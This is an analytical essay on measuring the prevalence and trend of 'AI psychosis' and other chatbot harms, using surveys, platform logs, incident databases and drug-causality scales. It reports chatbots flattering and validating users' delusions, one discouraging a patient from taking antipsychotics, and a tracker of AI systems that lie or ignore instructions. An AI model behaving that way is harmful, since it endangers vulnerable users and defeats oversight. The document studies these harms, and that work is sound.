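Many people in trouble never see a psychiatrist, but their friends may notice. To estimate how common AI psychosis is, Scott Alexander therefore surveyed Astral Codex Ten readers about people close to them. He invited readers without telling them the subject, so people with a story to tell had no special reason to respond. He mainly asked the 4,156 respondents whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. 1.7% said yes, and because some knew of more than one case, they reported 77 cases in total.

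Alexander guessed that each reader had about 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 contacts

77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. He estimated a rate of 1 in 100,000 when counting only people who had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic. The second estimate is based on six people, so chance alone could make it wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

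He checked the method by asking readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. The results were close to the known rates, at 0.3% against 0.4% for twins and 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels. This is a good test of the guess about 150 contacts, because if readers had been thinking of 75 people, both results should have been about half the known rate.

But people don't always know when a friend is delusional. If the readers would have noticed psychosis in only 50 of their 150 contacts, the rate would be about 1 in 2,700. They may also have counted people they weren't close to because the breakdown was memorable. Alexander offers the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it seems good enough for that.

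The reader survey is most useful for ruling out very high rates. If one person in a hundred developed noticeable AI psychosis each year, the readers should have known of about 6,200 cases. They reported only 77, so they would have had to miss almost 99% of them.

### Asking users directly

The results are very different when researchers ask people about their own beliefs. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, through a website that pays research participants. Of the 846 AI users in the final sample, 65 (7.7%) agreed that they had discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI. That share is over 100 times OpenAI's 0.07%.

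Agreeing with a statement on a form does not mean that someone has a delusion. Many healthy people would agree with another of the statements, that AI systems use data from their users to influence world events.

Surveys can produce false alarms too. Buck and Maheux removed 44 people who had failed at least one of two attention checks, but someone who clicks at random can still pass. If 2% of the remaining sample answered at random on the five-point scale, two-fifths of that group would seem to agree with any given statement. Those random answers alone would produce a rate of 0.8%, more than ten times OpenAI's figure, so a survey of this kind can't measure something that affects one person in a thousand.

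The differences between groups are more informative. Among people who scored high on a questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis, 17.8% agreed with the statement about hidden truths, compared with 3.6% of the others. The high scorers were also more likely to use AI several times a day. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. Buck and Maheux add that people who take paid online surveys may use AI more than other young adults do.

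### Asking clinicians

Surveying clinicians seems an efficient way to find rare cases because each clinician sees many patients. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association invited a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed psychologists to take a survey, and 1,242 (roughly 6%) responded. More than three-quarters of respondents had patients who had talked about using AI for mental health, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026).

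Although the invitations were random, the respondents were not a random sample, because psychologists whose patients keep bringing up ChatGPT have more reason to fill in a survey about chatbots. If such psychologists were three times as likely as others to respond, they would make up three-quarters of the respondents even if they were only half of all psychologists.

A smaller survey of members of the Society of Digital Psychiatry did not start from a random sample. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* covers 97 submissions from January and February 2026. Its headline finding is that a third of respondents had encountered someone who used AI for mental health purposes, but the question was whether they had treated any cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. They probably answered the question as written, since it would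 be strange if only a third of the members of a digital psychiatry society had met anyone who used AI for mental health when three-quarters of the psychologists in the larger survey had.

Even when a survey asks the right question, the share of clinicians who have seen a case differs from the share of patients affected. If one patient in 250 had such symptoms, a clinician with 100 patients would have a 33% chance of having at least one of them. If only one patient in 1,000 was affected, a clinician with 400 patients would have the same chance. The survey's result fits either rate, so interpreting it requires knowing how many patients each respondent had treated.

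Some clinicians have given figures for their own patients. For a *New York Times* article in January 2026, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences with patients who used chatbots. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises the article and mentions a forensic psychiatrist in California who cited two of the roughly 30 people she had evaluated in a year. That is about 7%, but two cases out of 30 are compatible with a rate anywhere from 1% to 22%. The people a forensic psychiatrist evaluates are also far from a representative sample of chatbot users.

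### Do the rates agree?

Apart from the young adults' survey, all of these population rates fall between about 0.01% and 0.15%. They count very different things.

| Source | What the rate counts | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | One week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | One week | 0.15% |
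| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | Eight days | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations in which this distortion seems to have happened | Eight days | 0.048% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen with chatbot use | Over three years | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients whom chatbot use seemed to harm in any way | All the records searched | 0.07% |
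| Astral Codex Ten | Readers' close contacts with signs of AI psychosis | About a year | 0.012% |
| Buck and Maheux | Young AI users who agreed that AI had revealed hidden truths | No set period | 7.7% |

Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% of patients "converges with evidence provided by OpenAI", and quote OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The figure for users is more than five times theirs. The figure for messages is close to theirs, but a share of messages can't be compared with a share of patients.

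At OpenAI's rate, about 151 of the hospital's 215,712 weekly ChatGPT users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in any one week. The Vanderbilt team found 28 patients in about 176 weeks. If each episode lasted three months and affected a different person, there would be about 2,000 such people over that period at OpenAI's rate, about 70 times as many as the team found.

This calculation is crude. Many of the patients didn't use ChatGPT every week, and at the end of 2022 hardly anyone did, so 2,000 could be much too high. Psychiatric patients are also more likely than other users to show signs of psychosis, which would make 2,000 too low. OpenAI also counted signs of illness whatever their cause, while the hospital team counted only patients whose notes linked a worsening of their condition to the chatbot.

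These differences could easily account for a 70-fold gap, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they would also have been compatible if the hospital had found 3 cases or 300, so their compatibility is very little evidence for either result.

Other matches in the table are even closer but no more meaningful, since some of this many small percentages were bound to match. The Danish rate equals OpenAI's to two decimal places, but the Danish rate covers any apparent harm to psychiatric patients, while OpenAI's covers signs of illness in the general public. Alexander's 0.012% is almost identical to Vanderbilt's 0.013%, but his figure comes from readers describing their friends over one year, while the hospital's covers its patients over more than three years.

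### What chat logs leave out

Platform logs are the largest of these sources and the only ones that record what the chatbot wrote, but they contain almost nothing about what happened to the user afterwards. If a flagged user stops writing, the company can't tell from the log whether they died, recovered or switched to another chatbot. OpenAI's 0.15% comes to 1.2 million flagged users out of 800 million. At the worldwide suicide rate, about 1,400 of 800 million people would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them had been flagged, fewer than one in 800 flagged users would have died that week.

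Companies also know little about the rest of a user's life. A log won't include three nights without sleep, a new drug or a diagnosis from ten years ago unless the user mentions it. Hospitals know the patient's history but seldom have the chats, which is why Bergson and colleagues call for future studies that include chat logs.

Everyone in the logs uses the chatbot, so the logs provide no comparison group of similar people who don't. Even if OpenAI could show that exactly 0.07% of its users were psychotic or manic in a given week, that would not show whether the figure would have been 0.05% or 0.09% without ChatGPT.

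Finally, outsiders can't check the results. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the AI models, so other researchers can criticise the definitions or try them on conversations of their own, but they can't rerun the analysis on the original 1.5 million. OpenAI gave even less detail about how it calculated its rates. Both companies choose what counts as a case, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the results because it is defending a group of lawsuits in California over harms of this kind. There is no sign that this distorted the estimates, and OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning is unflattering to the company.

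One clinician who answered the Society of Digital Psychiatry's survey proposed that companies share anonymised conversations with independent researchers, who could then assess how common the harms are. That would let outsiders measure precision and debate definitions using real examples. It wouldn't reveal who was hospitalised, because the companies don't have that information.

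## Whether rising counts mean rising harm

Most collections of AI incidents are growing quickly. The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The previous edition, as quoted by RockCyber, put the rise from 2023 to 2024 at 56.4%, so the annual count grew by about 55% two years in a row. The OECD's monitor reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026 and averaged more than 300 over recent months, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

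Some specialised trackers are growing even faster. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a list of cyberattacks in which the attackers apparently used AI, has 5 entries for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has British government funding, collects reports of AI systems that escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It logged more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

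### Three ways for a count to grow

Because a count of reports is the product of three quantities, its growth is the product of their growth:

growth in reports = growth in exposure × growth in harm per unit of exposure × growth in reporting probability

The AIID's count grew by a factor of 1.55 in 2025. Many different combinations would produce that figure, including these invented ones:

| What changed during the year | Exposure | Harm per use | Reporting probability | Reports | Total harm |
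|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More use | × 1.55 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.55 | × 1.55 |
| More dangerous products | × 1 | × 1.55 | × 1 | × 1.55 | × 1.55 |
| More reporting | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.55 | × 1.55 | × 1 |
| Much more use, much safer products, more reporting | × 3 | × 0.2 | × 2.58 | × 1.55 | × 0.6 |

In the last row, total harm falls by 40% while the database grows by 55%.

The number of reported incidents can change abruptly. In September 2026, OpenAI spoke of "dozens" of incidents involving its AI agents. Within days, the news site Axios reported that there had been tens of thousands, and not only at OpenAI. Marcus (2026) relayed the story in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* and noted that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. The known total had grown perhaps a thousandfold, but nothing suggests that agents had become proportionally more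 dangerous in those few days.

A database's overall total also can't be converted into a single meaningful rate, because its incidents involve different kinds of exposure to AI. Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database, for example, concerns a California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing, so the number of people using chatbots would be the wrong denominator. Trends differ by type of harm too. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports of people misusing AI, mostly for scams and disinformation, rose eightfold from 2022. Reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports in the category that includes chatbot delusions rose.

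### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for working out which of these changes caused a trend. It begins with a precise question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. For self-harm, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is the user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The question counts these conversations whether or not anyone was hurt afterwards.

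The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and grades the evidence for each. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash filings, ranks highest. Estimates that combine partial sources, such as surveys and user numbers, rank second, and a range from experts ranks third. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

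Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure in each period and classifies the trend:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

A trend is "unclassifiable" if the evidence can't establish either direction. Three of the paper's five worked cases are unclassifiable, including investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. But nobody knows how many scam attempts reached people, so Mengesha and colleagues couldn't tell whether each attempt had become more or less likely to succeed. The FBI's 2025 report was also the first with a section on AI, which makes it hard to compare AI-related complaints with the year before.

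### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025

There is no public count of the conversations relevant to the self-harm question, so Mengesha and colleagues used proxies to estimate the number. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% of them were in the US. To include other chatbots, the team divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.

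They then assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That adds up to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

Estimating harm required the share of these conversations that went badly. Based on OpenAI's test results for successive models, the estimated share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying these shares by the number of conversations in each month gave 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

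harm per exposure in 2024 = 2.4 / 4 = 60%

harm per exposure in 2025 = 4 / 12 ≈ 33%

change = 33% / 60% ≈ 0.56

The paper gives 0.55 but prints the division as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3. Bad conversations rose by two-thirds, while the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell by almost half. That makes the trend "mitigating", a label readers can easily misread as meaning that less harm occurred.

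Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". The method moves extra weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the direction of a trend is in doubt, so these weights are not simple probabilities. Before that adjustment, the same inputs give "mitigating" a weight of about 82%.

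### What the result depends on

The method is meant to estimate harm and exposure separately, but here the harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by a share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that share. Errors in the number of users therefore largely cancel, and the fall from 60% to 33% is little more than a summary of OpenAI's test results, weighted by the number of chatbot users each month.

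Those tests are a weak basis for the estimate. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were highly likely to produce bad responses, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. If the tests exaggerated every model's failures tenfold, there would have been 240,000 bad conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and harm per exposure would still have fallen to 56% of its earlier level.

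A more serious problem is that the tests may exaggerate the older models' failures more than the newer ones'. OpenAI built the tests around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10 of 100 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made from the older model's 10 failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 90%, so the company would seem to have made enormous progress.

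OpenAI also estimates that its rate of poor self-harm responses fell by 65% as it introduced new safeguards and an improved model. If this whole fall came at the start of October 2025, nothing had changed before then, and users grew steadily through the year, harm per exposure for 2025 would be about 0.77 of the 2024 level rather than 0.56, and the number of bad conversations would have risen 2.3-fold. Harm per exposure still falls under these assumptions, so the claim that responses improved is fairly safe if OpenAI's measurements are sound, though the size of the improvement is much less certain.

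The rise in total harm depends on a different assumption, that relevant conversations grew exactly as fast as users. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every week since January 2024. Bad conversations rose 2.5-fold if the true share in 2024 was 0.10%, but fell if it was above 0.25%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether people who joined in 2025 were more or less likely than earlier users to discuss suicide.

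The estimate also treats all chatbots as if they behaved like ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues point out that most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and that character platforms, which are popular with teenagers, tend to validate what users think. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Its conversations could have become worse while ChatGPT's improved, and the combined figure wouldn't show it.

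Yearly totals also hide changes within the year. A monthly calculation from the same inputs gives roughly 130,000 bad conversations in January 2024, 650,000 in July 2025 and 125,000 in December 2025. By these estimates, bad conversations fell by four-fifths in the last five months, yet comparing 2024 with 2025 shows only a rise. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier treats a spike and a reversal as steady change. The result also cannot be extended to 2026, because OpenAI has kept changing how ChatGPT handles these conversations, including ones in which the risk becomes clear only over time.

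The incident databases made almost no difference, and the classification would have been the same if both had been empty. The method uses their counts only as a minimum. Even with composite entries included, the AIID's minimum for 2025 was 10,014, against an estimate of 4 million. Mengesha and colleagues say the database figures at least point in the same direction, but the individual cases went from two to six. With counts that small, the underlying change could be anything from a fall of almost half to a thirtyfold rise.

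The method works better when somebody counts the harm independently. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends on the market share of the largest operator, Waymo, which is 49% or 68% depending on the source. The higher share implies fewer total miles and a rate of about 7.5 crashes per million miles, which is still below the 2024 rate.

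### When a stable bias cancels

A trend in reports can be accurate even if most harms go unreported, as long as the share that gets reported stays the same. If reports rise from 20 to 40, harms have doubled whether that share is 1% or 5%. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals, provided the way of measuring stays fixed.

Publicity can raise the count by making victims more likely to report. If 2,000 people are harmed each year and a famous case raises the reporting probability from 1% to 2%, the count goes from 20 to 40. The Human Line Project's cases rose from just over 50 in July 2025 to about 240 in late November, while news stories were introducing the group to the public. If reporting hadn't changed, the number of people harmed would have had to grow almost fivefold in four months, which seems unlikely. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that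 growing media scrutiny accounts for part of the rise in AI incidents.

One partial check is to sort cases by when the harm happened instead of when the report arrived. If a newspaper story prompts people to describe breakdowns from a year earlier, those cases count toward the earlier year, and some of the apparent growth disappears. Some false growth can remain, because people whose breakdown is recent may be the most likely to respond.

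Media attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's news reports into 14 themes and classifies each theme's share of the coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. Shares add up to 100%, so a surge of stories about deepfakes would reduce the share for privacy even if privacy incidents had increased. A declining share is evidence about what journalists are covering, and only very indirectly about harm.

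Some errors distort a trend even when they stay constant. Missing a fixed proportion of cases doesn't change the measured growth rate, but adding a fixed number of false alarms lowers it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. If the true rate doubles from 0.022% to 0.044%, the share of users flagged rises only from 0.07% to 0.09%, or by 28%. A company could therefore use the same detector for years and still badly underestimate how fast a rare problem was growing.

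### Conversations that Claude users rated

Anthropic's data show how a trend can mislead even when the measurement stays the same. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations only for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which it keeps for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025 and applied the same AI classifier to every month. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions rose over the period, including a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10% throughout.

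Unlike a database count, this is a share of a known number of conversations, so growth in Claude's traffic can't explain its rise. But users chose which conversations to rate, and their reasons may have changed. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 475 are complaints about mistakes, such as errors in code. If a better model eliminates those mistakes and the complaints stop, the worrying share rises from 5% to 9.5% (50 of 525), although the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed.

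Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They ruled out the simpler explanation that people had merely started using Claude for more personal subjects. Such use grew, but the rates also rose within the high-risk subjects. Users' vulnerability also seemed to increase, which could mean that more vulnerable people were giving ratings or that users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

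New models may have contributed, since the rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was spread over several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Signs that users had actually been affected, such as acting on a distorted belief, increased in the summer and then declined towards the end of the period. The data are a good reason to check random samples of conversations from each month for a worsening problem, but they don't establish that Claude became more harmful.

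Both this trend and the improvement found in ChatGPT's self-harm responses could be real, since they concern different products and mostly different harms.

### An incident index for insurers

Insurers want to know whether AI is becoming safer per use, much as they track deaths per mile driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to measure this in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Their incident index averages four series: generative AI incidents in the AIID, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The disclosures cover such things as banned accounts and material reported to child protection authorities. The usage index combines numbers of users, messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending, which counts double. They scaled each series to equal 1 in 2023, or in its first year with data.

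By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to 3.77 / 19.26, or about 20% of the 2023 level. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation without one or two of the series, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception excluded both the AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only the company disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

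These checks show that no single series is responsible for the fall, but they can't detect an error that the series share. The whole decline would disappear if an incident in 2025 was only a fifth as likely to be counted as one in 2023. Trout and colleagues think public interest in AI has brought more reports to the AIID while incidents that have become routine get less coverage, and they suspect the second effect is much larger. If so, true incidents have grown faster than the AIID's count, and the improvement is smaller than the index suggests. Atherton's remark about media scrutiny implies the reverse. Neither claim is based on a measurement of how likely incidents are to be reported.

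The company disclosures have a different bias. A banned account may represent a harm the company prevented, and a company that invests in detection will find more accounts to ban. Both effects inflate the incident index, so Trout and colleagues consider their estimate of the decline conservative in that respect.

The usage index is also a poor match for the incidents. Most incidents involve consumers, but the index gives double weight to business spending, which grew 25-fold. Trout and colleagues compared two figures from a single company, OpenAI's disclosures and the number of messages sent to ChatGPT. Between 2024 and 2025, disclosures grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold, so disclosures per message fell by about 12%. The underlying fall could be larger if detection improved.

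Trout and colleagues call their result directional but not definitive, which seems right for three yearly data points. They also warn that incidents can become rarer per use while the worst ones become more severe. They contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful death lawsuits of 2025. An index that only counts incidents gives each the same weight.

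## Whether the AI caused the harm

Counting cases, however carefully, can't show whether a particular person would have stayed well without the chatbot. Drug-safety reviewers face the same problem, because a patient who gets a rash while taking an antibiotic might have got it anyway. Zaki (2011) explains in *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* that doctors created standard scales hoping to make these judgements structured and repeatable.

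Reviewers check whether the problem began after the patient took the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped, and whether anything else could explain it. If the patient takes the drug again, reviewers also check whether the problem returns. A return can be strong evidence that the drug caused the problem, because the same coincidence is unlikely to happen twice.

### A psychosis that came back

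The San Francisco case study by Pierre and colleagues seems at first to meet the restart test. Their patient, Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never been psychotic. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her dead brother had left an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night questioning it. The chatbot told her that it could never replace her brother, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life" and that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him.

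Her delusions cleared up on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep because of air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother.

| | First episode | Recovery | Second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
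| ChatGPT | Overnight use of GPT-4o | Apparently stopped | Long conversations, by now with GPT-5 |
| Sleep | Very little | Hospital care, with medication for sleep if needed | Little |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |

Because all four factors changed together, the relapse can't show which of them mattered. Ms. A had already gone back to ChatGPT before the second spell of poor sleep, so chatbot use alone doesn't seem to have been enough to cause the relapse. Sleep loss alone may not have been enough either, since someone who works on call has presumably gone without sleep before.

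The chatbot had also changed. Ms. A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the idea that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they read her extensive chat logs from before her first admission and concluded that ChatGPT had clearly helped her first delusions to form.

A patient's return to chatbot use would be more informative if they were sleeping well and taking no stimulants. Doctors could not ethically arrange such a return, but some patients go back to chatbots on their own, and psychiatrists could record their sleep and medication when they do.

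### Scoring the case

The Naranjo scale, developed at the University of Toronto, assigns points to the answers to the reviewers' questions, with totals from −4 to 13. According to *Causality and preventability assessment of adverse drug events of antibiotics among inpatients*, a drug is rated a definite cause at 9 or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4 and a doubtful cause at 0 or less.

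Pierre and colleagues didn't use the scale, but they published enough facts to try it. Under the strict reading in the table, the answer is "don't know", which scores 0, wherever other changes make the result unclear.

| Question, shortened | Yes | No | ChatGPT, literal reading | ChatGPT, strict reading | Methylphenidate, literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
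| Did the problem come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Was the drug at toxic levels in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
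| Did a similar drug do this before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the problem? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **5** | **2** | **6** |

On a literal reading, the scale rates ChatGPT as a probable cause of Ms. A's psychosis. It gives methylphenidate the same rating, with one more point because psychosis is a known, though rare, side effect of stimulants. The scale can't be used to decide between them. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* points out that it assesses one drug at a time and ignores interactions. An interaction between the chatbot, the stimulant and the sleep loss is one of the likelier explanations for Ms. A's psychosis.

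On the strict reading, ChatGPT is only a possible cause, and that rating means very little. In *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines*, nine patients with an eye inflammation all scored 2, gaining points for timing and objective evidence and losing points for other causes. Any confirmed psychosis that began after someone started using a chatbot would score at least 2 on those three questions. Most of the roughly 270,000 coincidental cases expected each year among a billion users could therefore count as possible harms.

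The result also depends heavily on single judgements. In *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*, a tuberculosis drug scored 4 as the cause of a patient's psychosis, but would have scored 7 if the doctors had ruled out the patient's other medicines as causes. The choice of scale matters too. *A multi-center cross-sectional study of Chinese Herbal Medicine-Drug adverse reactions* reports that an expert committee in Singapore judged the same 18 suspected reactions to Chinese herbal medicine on two scales. The committee rated 12 of them unlikely on the World Health Organization's scale, but only 6 doubtful on Naranjo's.

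Often nobody knows the answers to the Naranjo scale's questions. In *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital. Staff there had answered "unknown" to four of the ten questions more than 85% of the time. A support group's web form will usually provide even less information. The questions are probably more useful as a checklist for interviewers than as a score.

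### A transcript from a manic episode

Even a good transcript may not show whether the AI caused the harm. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights and had long conversations with ChatGPT about his supposed spiritual awakening.

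The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, its reply included "You're not broken. You're expanding". Shah and Morrin found no sign in the transcript that he had asked for such support, though he might have asked for it in another chat.

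They consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode. His recovery isn't evidence that the chatbot caused it either. The hospital's care plan included "no ChatGPT", but he also slept, stopped taking drugs and received the antipsychotic olanzapine.

The chatbot's influence is easier to trace in his refusal of olanzapine in the emergency department. The chatbot had discouraged him from taking the drug, and he said that its advice had influenced him. But he might have refused the drug without any advice, since he stopped taking it again some weeks later, after his family and doctors had restricted his chatbot use.

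Other published cases have similar complications. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists a 41-year-old man who became paranoid after long hours of work with AI tools. He was also sleeping very little, used cannabis and anabolic steroids, and had a history of drug-induced psychosis. The case of psychosis from sodium bromide is much clearer, because the 60-year-old patient had no reported psychiatric history. Bromide is also an established cause of psychosis, and a blood test can confirm the poisoning.

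### Triggering an illness or making it worse

A chatbot can trigger an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or amplify one that has already begun. It can also merely appear in the content of delusions that would have occurred anyway, as radios and televisions have done. For the Vanderbilt hospital study, Bergson and colleagues sorted their 28 patients with AI psychosis into categories proposed by other researchers:

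| Category | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user through dialogue | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusions | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Only three patients count as catalyst cases, although 17 were in their first psychotic episode. Much of the gap comes from the definition, which requires a previously healthy person. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so few more at this hospital could have qualified.

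In the Human Line Project's reports, by contrast, Morrin and colleagues found a suspected first mental illness in 45% of the accounts and a worsening of an existing one in 11%. Part of the difference comes from who joins a support group, but it is also very hard to tell from a short account whether an illness is new. The clinicians' agreement about first illnesses, corrected for chance, was only 0.35 out of 1.

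All six patients in the "object" category had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis, so the category isn't only about the content of their delusions. Bergson and colleagues separately grouped patients whose delusions featured AI but who had no recorded chatbot use. Raters also had to choose one category per patient, though a man who thinks ChatGPT is a god may also have had ChatGPT agree with him.

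Amplification is a form of causation, though people sometimes excuse the chatbot because the patient was already ill. If someone would have had strange ideas for two weeks at home, but instead spends two months in hospital because a chatbot kept endorsing those ideas, the chatbot caused the hospital stay, even if it didn't cause the first strange idea.

The same case of psychosis can also depend on both the person's vulnerability and the chatbot, so blaming one doesn't leave less blame for the other. Suppose 20 in every 10,000 vulnerable people become psychotic each year without chatbots and 40 in every 10,000 do with them, while the rate for everyone else is 1 in 10,000 either way. Of the 40 cases among vulnerable users, 20 would not have happened without chatbots, and 39 would not have happened without the vulnerability. These add up to 59, more than the 40 cases, because at least 19 of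 the cases required both.

*AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues that AI psychosis is a familiar illness in a modern form, but grants that a chatbot makes collusion with a delusion easier because it replies. These points are compatible, since a familiar illness can have a new cause. The Vanderbilt categories do not establish that amplification occurred, because the raters inferred it from clinicians' notes and nobody observed how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

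### When the illness comes first

Illness could also lead to chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and wants to talk, and at four in the morning there may be nothing but a chatbot to talk to. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse.

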